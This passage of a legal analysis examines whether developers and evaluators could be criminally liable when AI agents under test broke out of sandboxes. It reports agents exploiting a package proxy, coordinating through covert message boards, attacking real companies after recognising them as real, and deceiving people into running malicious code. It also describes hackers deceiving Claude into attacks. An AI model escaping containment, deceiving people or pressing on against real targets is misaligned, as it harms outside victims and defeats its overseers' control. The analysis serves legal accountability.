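- Was the defendant aware of it? Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed is only negligence.
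- Was it unjustified to take the risk? Surgeons knowingly take large risks with patients' lives, and they are not reckless if the operation is the patient's best chance.
- Was disregarding it a gross departure from lawful conduct? Ordinary carelessness is not enough.

The risk must concern an element of the offence. For an offence of damaging computers, the prosecutor would have to show that staff foresaw a risk of damage to somebody's computer, but not that they foresaw exactly how the agent would cause the damage.

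English law is less demanding. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, settled the test in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out on the concrete. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed the boys' convictions and overruled an earlier test, under which people could be reckless about an obvious risk they had never thought of. Defendants are now reckless if they are aware of a risk and taking it is unreasonable in the circumstances they know about. The risk does not have to be substantial, and taking it does not have to be a gross departure from reasonable conduct. Australia's federal Criminal Code requires a substantial risk but not a gross departure.

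Defendants in all three countries can deny that they saw the risk, but a jury does not have to believe them. Their denial is less plausible the more obvious the danger was and the more expertise they have.

Wilful blindness differs from recklessness because it is a way of proving knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, Pentalpha copied a French competitor's deep fryer, then had a lawyer check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find Pentalpha wilfully blind to the competitor's patent. But it rejected the lower court's weaker test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", which would have brought the doctrine close to recklessness. An evaluator who was wilfully blind would already be aware of a serious risk, as recklessness requires, so the doctrine makes a difference only for offences that require knowledge.

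### Three tests compared

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all ran their tests with safeguards switched off, but they handled internet access differently. The table gives the likely answers for each arrangement under the American definition, although English law would probably govern a case against the institute.

| | OpenAI: one controlled link | Anthropic: wrongly believed sealed | UK institute: internet deliberately on |
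|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk? | Probably | Probably, since the connection was open | Probably |
| Aware of it? | Of some risk, but perhaps not of how large it was | Apparently not | Of the open connection, yes; of the deception, unclear |
| Unjustified? | Arguably, if the test could have run without the link | Yes, since the connection served no purpose | Hardest to show |
| Gross departure? | Arguable, mainly because of poor monitoring | Unlikely without awareness | Doubtful |

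OpenAI's is the closest case. The agents' link to the outside was an internal package proxy, a server that supplied them with outside software (Virtualization Review, 2026). OpenAI could argue that nobody could have consciously disregarded the proxy's flaw, because it was previously unknown. But the relevant risk is that the agents would get out and damage someone's computer, whichever flaw they used. OpenAI was testing the agents on exploiting software, and the proxy was software they might exploit. In Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, Joe Patrice similarly finds it odd to plead ignorance of an ability that the experiment was designed to look for.

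The number of agents also made an escape more likely. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, cites METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. A barrier that would probably hold against one agent may not hold against hundreds that share what they find. This is evidence of how large the risk was, but it is little evidence of what staff were aware of, unless they knew or suspected that their agents could cooperate in this way.

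OpenAI's sandbox would be evidence for both sides. A company builds one because it recognises the danger of running such agents without containment, which helps a prosecutor prove awareness of the risk. But someone who takes a precaution and honestly thinks it is enough has not disregarded the risk. The case would probably depend on how much danger OpenAI's staff thought remained after they built the sandbox, so any internal warnings would be very important evidence.

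The accusation of recklessness against Anthropic fails because its staff weren't aware of the risk. They thought the models had no internet access, much as the boys in *R v G* thought the fire would go out. Lowenstein notes that the earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first review dated to April, so the mistake went unnoticed for months. That is a good argument for negligence, but it doesn't show that anyone knew of the danger and ignored it. A prosecutor could say that everyone knows contractors sometimes misconfigure networks, but knowing that is very different from being aware of a substantial risk that a particular sandbox is open.

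The UK institute opened the connection itself, so it cannot claim that it didn't know about the connection. Its staff would have a better argument that they did not foresee what the agent would do with the access, since the agent had no instruction to deceive a volunteer or invent supporters. The institute says it cannot yet tell whether the agent understood that the people were real. Lowenstein thinks the answer may affect how investigators assess foreseeability and supervision, but recklessness depends on what the humans were aware of.

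### Whether safety testing justifies the risk

All three evaluators can argue that they were trying to protect the public by finding out what a model could do if misused. This argument would help them because the Model Penal Code takes the "nature and purpose" of the conduct into account. A developer's tests also serve its business, but that alone does not defeat the justification, just as being paid does not make the risks a surgeon takes unjustified.

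However, a good purpose justifies only the risks that it requires. Anthropic's tests were meant to run without a connection, so if staff had known that one was open, they would have had no excuse for leaving it open. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, but the company could probably have copied a fixed set into the sandbox beforehand and cut the link. A jury might therefore find that running the test was justified but keeping the link open was not.

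The agents' internet access is the easiest practice to justify, because it was part of what the institute wanted to measure and a real attacker's agent would be online. The institute could have required a person to approve each message to an outsider, but this would have made the test slower and less realistic. Some of its other practices are harder to defend on those grounds. For example, Lowenstein reports that agents could reuse credentials left by earlier agents, which does not seem to have helped the measurement.

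Facts that satisfy one requirement thus tend to make the other harder to meet. An evaluator who opens a connection because the test needs it obviously knows about it but has a good reason, while one who leaves a connection open by accident has no good reason but usually does not know about it. A defendant is at greatest legal risk if it knew about a connection that the test did not need, and of the three, OpenAI is closest to that position.

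Monitoring may matter more than safeguards in deciding whether there was a gross departure. Patrice calls removing the guardrails the industry's standard way of testing a model's hacking ability. A common practice can still be grossly unsafe, but a prosecutor would struggle to persuade a jury that nearly everyone in the field behaves like a criminal. Failing to watch the agents is harder to excuse as a requirement of the test. OpenAI's agents were active in Hugging Face's systems for about four and a half days. The institute stopped its agent in less than four days, after an alert about traffic to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. That alert came from general security monitoring, not from anyone supervising the test, so the institute's record is better than OpenAI's but not especially good.

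### The disagreement over how high the bar is

Patrice thinks OpenAI's test lacked the "hallmarks of criminal recklessness". He compares switching off the safeguards to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test, which does not make the crash test a crime, and points out that OpenAI tried to contain its models.

The comparison is fair for the safeguards, but a crash test is safe for bystanders because it happens behind walls. Whether removing the brakes is reckless depends on how good the walls are and what the engineers know about them. On this comparison, Anthropic's engineers thought they were on a closed track when a gate was open. OpenAI's engineers knew about the gate and trusted the lock. The institute tested on a public road, so it would need a much better reason and closer supervision.

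Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, also doubts that a prosecution would succeed. He said a company or individual would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway (Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026).

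Practical certainty about a result is a higher bar than recklessness, and under the Model Penal Code a person who has it acts knowingly. Someone who puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at another person and pulls the trigger will probably do no harm, yet this is a textbook example of extreme recklessness. Calo may have been describing what a hacking charge would require in practice, and scepticism on that point is well founded. But if a statute requires only recklessness, a prosecutor does not have to show that OpenAI's staff were nearly sure of an escape.

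The lawyers at Ballard Spahr disagree with Patrice and think a prosecutor could call OpenAI's test reckless. The facts they rely on establish a risk and suggest that OpenAI was aware of it. But they do not address the test's purpose or the precautions, about which OpenAI would have the most to say.

### Whether one company's disclosure proves another's awareness

Elimu Kajunju argued to Johnson that only the first company could claim ignorance of what its agents might do. Kajunju was talking about knowledge, but the argument works much better for recklessness, because a developer that has read about several break-ins can be aware of a substantial risk without knowing that a break-in is under way. Calo agrees to some extent, and said that proving anticipation "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

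However, the argument does not apply retroactively. Anthropic's fourth case dates from January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was the first developer to disclose that its agent had broken into a real system, but not the first to have it happen. OpenAI's agent also entered the Medicare portal three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the company says it did not know until August. Neither event is evidence of what anyone knew in July.

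The UK institute's agent started contacting people on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models, so someone there had probably read about the attack by then. A prosecutor could use the news coverage to show that staff had notice of the danger. In American courts, the hearsay rule does not exclude a report offered only to show its effect on the reader.

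It is less clear what risk the institute had notice of. OpenAI had disclosed that agents broke out of a sandbox to steal the answers to a test. The institute's agent didn't break out of anything, and its misconduct was mostly deception. Lowenstein stresses that the three incidents came from materially different control failures. American courts often admit earlier accidents as proof of notice only if they are substantially similar to the one at issue, and a defence lawyer could point to many differences. But both incidents involved an agent that harmed outsiders in pursuit of its task. If the risk is described that broadly, OpenAI's disclosure was a clear warning to anyone about to put a similar agent online.

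Later disclosures make such differences harder to rely on, because developers now have examples of many kinds of misconduct. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several examples that OpenAI has admitted since the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a covert message board and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users.

The disclosures also help to show whether the risk is substantial. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. A developer decides to run a whole programme of tests, so the relevant risk is the chance of at least one break-in across the programme. If each run carries an independent chance *p* of a break-in, that risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* runs. At Anthropic's rate, it is about 4% for 1,000 runs and 35% for 10,000. The runs were not fully independent, because four of the six runs with break-ins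 belonged to the same incident. Counting the three incidents instead lowers the figure for 10,000 runs to about 19%, which few people would call an insubstantial risk of breaking into a stranger's computer.

These figures come from tests in which something had gone wrong with the network, so they do not apply to a developer that has fixed the problem. The disclosures as a whole may prove that a developer was aware of the danger, but a prosecutor must also prove that it disregarded the danger. A developer that read about the Hugging Face attack, checked its connections and had someone watch the agents would be in a fairly strong position even if an agent then escaped by a new route, unlike one that read the same reports and changed nothing. However, merely neglecting to check would not amount to wilful blindness.

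### Offences for which recklessness is enough

Even a plainly reckless developer would be guilty of few existing offences. Under the main US hacking law, recklessness matters only for damage that follows an intentional break-in. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. Patrice suggests that the federal identity-theft statute could apply to the stolen credentials, but that statute requires a person to act "knowingly". Pennsylvania's offence of giving false information to the police has the same requirement.

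A few state hacking laws cover reckless acts as well as intentional ones. Connecticut's section 53a-251 applies to a person who "intentionally or recklessly", and without authorization, takes, alters or damages data meant for use by a computer system, and Delaware has a similar provision. A prosecutor would not need to prove an intentional break-in. The incident would need some connection to the state, and the prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that the developer had taken the data when the agent copied it. Even so, these laws seem to fit a careless test better than the federal law does.

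Recklessness matters more in offences against people's physical safety. Many states punish anyone who recklessly puts another person in danger of death or serious injury, and a reckless killing is usually manslaughter. Pennsylvania also has an offence of recklessly causing a catastrophe, which covers any means of causing "potentially widespread injury or damage". None of the disclosed incidents is known to have put anyone in physical danger. The false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 might have done so if it had sent armed police to somebody's home, but it ended up in spam. If an agent under test shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, prosecutors could consider manslaughter without having to prove that anyone intended to access the hospital's systems.

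England has an offence of recklessly damaging property, but under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, changing the contents of a computer counts as damaging it only if the change impairs its physical condition. Prosecutors would otherwise have to use the Computer Misuse Act, which requires knowledge that the act was unauthorised. English law therefore has the easier test of recklessness but hardly any offence to apply it to in these cases.

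### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to create offences that fit these facts. Hawley announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release of 1 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, and described it as a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Murphy's release had a heading about forcing developers to "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time".

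It is unclear how far the bill has got. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported on 2 October that the senators had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it as already introduced. No bill number or official text appears to have become public. (The similarly named AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, is a different bill, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July.)

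The fullest summary is in Chinese, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. According to this account, the bill would amend the CFAA and set separate standards, each with criminal and civil liability:

- A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.
- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss.

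The operator standard makes little sense as worded, because it attaches recklessness to the agent. It may be a garbled version of "knowingly or recklessly causes". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) supports that reading, since it describes Hawley's plan as making users liable for reckless deployment. But it also describes developers as liable for reckless design, whereas "should have known" is a negligence standard. Whichever version the senators choose, the bill would do little about test accidents if it kept the requirement of intentional access.

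If the bill removes that requirement and 葉 is right about developers, the dispute in the Hugging Face case would be over whether the sandbox was a reasonable precaution. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it was testing the models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny that it should have known about that ability. A prosecutor could then point to the unnecessary link and the poor monitoring without proving what any particular employee was aware of. OpenAI could also be charged as a reckless operator, but that would bring back the difficult questions about awareness and justification.

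For Anthropic, the choice between the two versions would probably decide the outcome. Its staff did not know about the open connection, so a recklessness standard would protect them. Under a negligence standard, a prosecutor could argue that a developer that knows its model can hack should check for itself that the sandbox is closed, whatever a contractor has told it. Irregular did not build the model, and it is unclear whether supplying the test environment would make it an operator.

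In the UK test, the institute was the operator and Anthropic was the developer. The institute might be liable for reckless deployment, although a US case against part of a foreign government would face immunity problems. Anthropic's liability would depend on whether it was reasonable to let a government tester work without the usual filters. It probably was, since the purpose was to find out what the model could do. The bill would need to make this clear, because developers that feared prosecution for other people's tests might stop giving outside evaluators access without those filters.

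The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could punish only a repetition of these events. It also might not cover internal tests if the final text covers only agents that someone has "deployed", or products on the market. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley gave the examples of an agent crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank. He spoke of agents as products, but OpenAI's research model was never meant to be one.

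Hawley also lacks the support of much of his party. Roll Call reports that the other Republicans on his subcommittee mostly emphasised competition with China, as President Trump has.

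## The innocent agent doctrine: committing a crime through another

Unless Congress passes something like the Hawley and Murphy bill, prosecutors will have to work with older rules. A conviction over something like the false tip in Philadelphia would need some way of joining a person's state of mind to an act that the person did not do. Criminal law has had one for centuries. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to carry out a crime is guilty as if they had done it themselves. (The "agent" here is the human go-between, not software.)

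### How the doctrine works

The standard example is *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse didn't, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. As Australia's Attorney-General's Department explains in *Innocent agency*, a guide for practitioners, the law treats the boy's act as the mother's own, so she was guilty of murder.

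The argument has three steps. The mother had the mental element for murder because she intended the baby to die. She caused the boy's act by handing over poison under a false description. The boy was not guilty because he was too young and did not know what was in the vial. If a knowing adult had given the dose, that adult would have been the murderer and the mother at most an accomplice. The federal accomplice provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), requires two guilty parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), so it does not apply when the one who acted was a child or a program.

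The doctrine can apply even when the crime does not go as planned. The mother in *Michael* had never asked the boy to do anything. In *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573), a man who meant to kill his wife gave her a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their daughter, who died. He was guilty of murdering the daughter, while his wife, who knew nothing about the poison, was innocent. In both cases, however, the defendant intended to kill someone.

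Modern statutes keep the same structure. Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, people who act with the kind of culpability an offence requires are accountable for it if they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry it out. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Liability for conduct of another; complicity* copies this almost word for word. The person behind the crime must therefore have intent if the offence requires it, but recklessness is enough for an offence that requires only recklessness.

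The federal version, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if that person or someone else had done it directly. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts require both the mental element of the underlying offence and an intention to make the go-between do the act. In *United States v. Lee* (2010), the defendant had intended a government office to issue a fraudulent driving licence, and the Ninth Circuit thought it irrelevant whether the clerk who produced it knowingly took part in the fraud or was "merely an innocent pawn".

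### Whether software can be the go-between

The Model Penal Code requires an innocent "person", which makes it hard to apply to AI. The Code defines the word to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. Kentucky's version, which FindLaw reproduces in *Liability for conduct of innocent or irresponsible person*, extends to "anyone" who is not guilty because they were unaware of the crime, but that still seems to mean a person. The Australian provision requires the conduct of "another person". A judge could read the Code's definition as leaving room for AI, since it only lists what the word includes, but judges are usually reluctant to stretch a criminal statute that far.

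Section 2(b) is easier to apply because its text refers to an act and does not mention a go-between. The official note to the 1948 revision, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Principals* (2011), uses the phrase "innocent agent or instrumentality", and software could well be an instrumentality. Courts often describe the go-between as another person, but their cases have involved human go-betweens.

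A prosecutor may not need the doctrine, however, because software can be a tool, like the screwdriver a burglar uses to open a window. The Second Circuit did not rely on innocent agency when it upheld Morris's conviction for releasing his worm, and the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool. Alldridge (1990), in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, argues that criminal codes don't need a special provision even for human go-betweens, such as the boys Fagin sends to steal handkerchiefs in *Oliver Twist*.

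The tool theory works best for crimes defined by a result. A person who intentionally causes a death can be guilty of murder, whatever means they used. The theory is less convincing for crimes defined by a particular act, such as those under the CFAA, which punishes whoever "accesses" a computer. Section 2(b) could help because a prosecutor would only have to prove that OpenAI willfully caused the access to Hugging Face's servers, not that OpenAI itself accessed them.

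Paul Ohm's suggestion of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" is close to the test in section 2(b) of whether the act would be an offence if a person had done it directly. In the Hugging Face case the act plainly would be, but the prosecutor would still have to prove both mental elements.

### Hallevy's three models

The best-known attempt to fit AI into these rules is *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) by Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law. It proposes three models of liability: perpetration through another, natural and probable consequence, and direct liability of the machine.

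Perpetration through another applies the innocent agent doctrine to a person who commits a crime through an AI system. *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence* (Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, 2022) gives two of Hallevy's examples. In one, a programmer designs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night. In the other, the owner of a servant robot orders it to assault intruders. In both cases, the human is guilty of what the robot did.

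That result is clearly right, but the reasoning is muddled. Hallevy compares the machine to both a child and a screwdriver. Only the child is a legal person whose innocence needs explaining, so if AI is like a screwdriver, the model adds nothing to the ordinary law about tools. More importantly, somebody wanted the crime in both examples, and apparently nobody did in the tests.

The natural-and-probable-consequence model borrows from a rule about accomplices that some American states still apply. If two people plan a burglary and one assaults the householder, the other may be guilty of the assault too, because violence is a natural and probable consequence of burglary. Hallevy would extend the rule to programmers and users whose system commits an offence they did not plan.

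However, the rule requires an initial crime. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, notes that the accomplice must have been aware of some criminal scheme. Kingston doubts that people who programmed a system for a lawful purpose could be convicted under this rule of an offence that requires knowledge, though they might be convicted of an offence of negligence. A capture-the-flag exercise against a practice machine is lawful, so a prosecutor would have no initial crime from which the break-in could follow.

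The rule is also losing support, because it allows people to be convicted of intentional crimes that they merely should have foreseen. The Model Penal Code omits it, and California abolished it for murder in 2018. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court ended a related English rule, under which foreseeing that an accomplice might commit a further crime was enough for guilt.

Hallevy's main illustration doesn't support the argument either. In 1981 a robot killed a worker at a Japanese motorcycle factory, supposedly after identifying him as a threat to its mission and calculating that the best response was to push him into another machine. Factory robots of that period repeated programmed movements and could not judge anyone a threat, so the death looks like an ordinary industrial accident.

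Direct liability would make the AI system itself the offender. Kingston thinks this is most plausible for offences that require no mental element, such as speeding by a self-driving car, but points out that it raises odd questions about defences, such as whether a malfunctioning program could plead insanity or an infected one intoxication. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) make a more careful case by analogy with corporations, which the law already punishes. They reject the idea because of its drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would require. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, along with broader civil liability.

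If courts judged models by their reasoning traces, the verdicts in Anthropic's incidents could be strange, and none would give anyone at Anthropic a reason to check the network. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real and did not stop in any of them, though Anthropic says that in two it rationalised that the company must be part of the exercise. It might therefore be guilty in at least the other two. Claude Mythos 5, whose package did harm on other people's machines, would have a defence of mistake, because it had concluded that everything was simulated. The internal research model had already broken in when it concluded that its target was real, but it then stopped, so it would probably have the best defence.

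### Anthropic's false instruction

At first glance, Anthropic's tests resemble *Michael*. Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, much as the mother told the nurse that the poison was medicine. Anthropic first said that Claude therefore mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. It later softened this explanation, but the traces offer some support for it.

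The false statement may well have contributed to the attacks. Before publishing the malicious package, Mythos 5 wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the connection's security certificates, and partly because it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic accepts that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had stated that they were online. The prompt also put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. A prosecutor could therefore reasonably argue that the people who set up the test caused the model's actions.

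But those people believed the prompt too. Suppose that in *Michael* a chemist had put poison in the bottle by mistake, and the mother had passed it on believing it was medicine. The boy would still have given the dose and the baby would still have died, but nobody would have been a murderer. The chemist might have been negligent, and so might the mother if she had ignored a strange smell. The result is the same under the Model Penal Code, where a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the mental element of the offence.

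The doctrine can attribute one party's act to another only if the other party has a guilty mind, so it does not solve the problem of the Philadelphia tip, which nobody at Anthropic knew about at the time. In the Hugging Face case, even causation is doubtful. Section 2(b) would require OpenAI to have willfully caused the access, but OpenAI had built a sandbox to prevent it.

### When somebody would be guilty

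Small changes to the facts would produce a guilty principal. Suppose an evaluator knows that the connection is live, tells the model that it isn't, and expects the agent to stay on the practice machine. This evaluator is aware only of a risk that the agent will go beyond that machine. That would probably not be enough for the CFAA, though it might be for a law that covers recklessness, such as Connecticut's.

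An evaluator who also knows which target the agent will attack is in a worse legal position. If an evaluator watched Opus 4.7 give up on its simulated target and attack the real company of the same name, then started the next run without changing anything, they could be almost certain that the model would attack the company again. Because they knew who the victim would be, a jury could quite easily conclude that they intended the access.

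The clearest case is an evaluator who wants to break into a real company's systems, gives the agent the company's address and tells it that this is a simulation. The case parallels *Michael*, with the prompt in place of the false description of the poison. Here the false statement would help the prosecution, because it would be evidence that the evaluator planned to get around the model's training.

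Something similar has already happened outside testing. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used Claude against about thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases. The hackers had told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. They are guilty whether a court calls Claude an innocent agent or a tool.

The guilty person may be someone other than the one who writes the prompt. Suppose a contractor's employee secretly opens the connection so that an agent will attack a business rival, and the evaluator's staff then write the prompt and start the test in good faith. The staff are innocent go-betweens, and because they are human, they meet the Model Penal Code's requirement of a "person". The employee is therefore guilty of the break-in committed through them.

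A go-between can also stop being innocent partway through. A nurse who realised that the vial contained poison and gave the dose anyway would be a murderer herself. Opus 4.7 arguably did something similar when it recognised that a system was real and carried on. A guilty human principal would still be liable, since section 2(b) applies whether the go-between is guilty or innocent, and the Australian provision does not require proof of innocence either. But if no human is guilty, the only remaining candidate for liability is the software, which no one can prosecute.

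### The responsibility gap

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that there is a "responsibility gap" in such cases, a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines that nobody sufficiently controls. Krook focuses mainly on AI agents that hire people through online platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. An agent planning a terrorist attack could pay one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack and a third to rent storage space. Each job is legal and none of the three knows about the plan, so they are all innocent agents. Their orders come from software, and if the software came up with the crime by itself, its user is innocent too.

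The UK AI Security Institute's test came close to this when its agent asked real people to run malicious code. Anyone who ran it without knowing it was malicious would have been an innocent agent in the traditional sense, but apparently no guilty person would have been using them to commit the crime.

Krook tries to measure the gap by asking, in five scenarios, whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired human would each be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. This count exaggerates the problem because five of the answers concern the AI agent, which cannot be liable under present law. A scenario also has a gap only if nobody in it is liable, so a "no" for one party does not establish one.

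Krook understates the problem by relying on an English rule that *Jogee* ended in 2016. He cites a 1985 case for the claim that a user who orders one crime is also responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intention, so some of the users he counts as liable might not be.

In the scenario closest to the tests, a user gives a lawful instruction and the agent commits a crime to carry it out. Krook finds that neither the user nor the developer is liable, because the user did not intend the crime and the developer did not foresee it. That is probably right about the CFAA. But in a test, the developer is often also the user. It chooses the task, the network and the safeguards, and it can hardly call hacking unforeseeable. Claims based on carelessness are therefore much stronger than against the distant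 developer Krook has in mind.

It is also debatable whether a gap in the criminal law is a defect. Most accidents, including fatal ones, lead to no conviction, and few people think they all should. Krook objects that the victim suffers an injustice and nobody has a reason to be more careful next time. But civil liability also exists to compensate victims and deter carelessness, so the objection is strong only if civil claims fail as well.

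Trying too hard to close the gap may put the blame on whichever human is nearest. Krook notes that the authorities may be tempted to pursue the hired helper if that is the only person they can identify. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes a case in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. In a laboratory, the backup driver's equivalent would be the engineer on duty.

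Krook's own proposals carry some of this danger. He would make users and hired helpers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Helpers would then lose the protection that innocent agency gives people deceived into taking part in a crime. The person who bought the backpack could be guilty because everyone supposedly knows that AI agents are risky to work for.

Krook also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. It would cover the hackers who tricked Claude, but it could also cover evaluators, who routinely run models without safeguards, and outside researchers, who look for ways around safeguards so that developers can fix the weaknesses. Krook acknowledges the problem for researchers. The offence would need an exemption for testing, and with that exemption it would not apply to the incidents of 2026.

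Krook suggests strict liability offences for developers over "systemic risks", by analogy with chemical plants that pollute a river. He defines these risks as large-scale harms to whole societies, economies or infrastructures. The disclosed incidents were all far smaller, so a law with this threshold would not change the developers' liability for them.

His most useful idea for these cases comes from Australian company law, where courts can infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A prosecutor would then not need to find one employee who knew the prompt was false.

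## Vicarious liability: treating the agent like an employee or contractor

Companies are often liable for crimes and civil wrongs committed by their employees, even when managers neither wanted nor knew about them. This doctrine is called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It applies in tort, the area of civil law that compensates people for injuries and losses, and also in criminal law, where the US federal version is unusually broad. If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, the developer's own state of mind during a test would hardly matter.

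### What employers answer for

An employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. The claimant must prove the tort, but not that the employer was at fault. A delivery company that trained and supervised a driver perfectly must still pay if the driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to a customer. The usual justification is that the company profits from the work, controls how employees do it and can insure against accidents.

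The classic case on the scope of employment is *Joel v Morison* (1834). A cart knocked down a pedestrian in London, and its owner argued that the driver had no reason to be in that part of the city. The judge told the jury that the owner was liable if the driver had made a detour while on the owner's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own". Similarly, under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, an act is outside the scope of employment if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. California courts also ask whether the act was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to treat the loss as a cost of the employer's business.

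The criminal form of vicarious liability dates from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). An assistant traffic manager at the railroad had paid a sugar company illegal rebates on its freight charges. The railroad objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders, but the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that companies carried out most of the country's business, and that the government could not control abuses if companies were immune. Under the rule federal courts now apply to crimes generally, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

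A company can be convicted of an employee's crime even if it had forbidden the crime. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions to the city. His managers had told him not to take part in any such boycott, and he said he had ignored them because he was angry at the supplier's representative. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the company's conviction. The requirement that the employee act to benefit the company is also easy to meet. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld a company's fraud conviction although its vice-president's scheme had partly cheated the company, because he also hoped to win the company favour with the Secretary of Agriculture.

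Many states require prosecutors to prove more. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is guilty of most serious offences only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated them.

### Testing Ohm's substitution

Paul Ohm suggested to the Senate replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", a change that would have a larger effect than adding intent. An employee who used other people's credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and download private code would be guilty under section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA. Because the employee would have been working on an assignment from OpenAI, OpenAI would be guilty too under *New York Central*. Under *Hilton Hotels*, the sandbox OpenAI built to prevent the break-in would not be a defense. The sandbox is OpenAI's best evidence against recklessness, but here it would mainly affect the company's sentence.

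Substituting an employee for the agent gives less dramatic results in the other cases. An employee who believed, as Claude Mythos 5 did, that everything was simulated would probably have lacked the intent the CFAA requires, so there would be no crime to attribute to Anthropic. Anthropic could be guilty if an employee knowingly kept attacking a real company, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. In Philadelphia, an employee who invented a witness statement would have committed an offence. But Pennsylvania follows the Model Penal Code on corporate crime, so Anthropic would be guilty only if someone senior had been involved or had recklessly tolerated the practice.

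Current law does not treat an AI agent as an employee or contractor. The Restatement (Third) of Agency defines agency as a relationship to which two persons consent, and a program is not a person. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Restatement's position that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Under the Restatement, this remains true when a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. A court would therefore treat the agent's acts as OpenAI's own acts, carried out with a tool, and ask what OpenAI's people intended.

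The criminal doctrine has the same limit. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that corporate crime still presupposes a culpable human whose intent courts can attribute to the company. Under *New York Central*, courts can attribute an employee's guilt to the employer, but only if a person is guilty in the first place.

Ohm does not seem to disagree. According to Roll Call, he told the senators that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. His comparison with an employee works better as an argument for changing the law, since a victim suffers the same harm whether an employee or a program breaks in. The developer also has more control over its agents than an employer has over its staff. It can read their reasoning traces, retrain them and halt every copy at once. Anthropic stopped all its hacking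 tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

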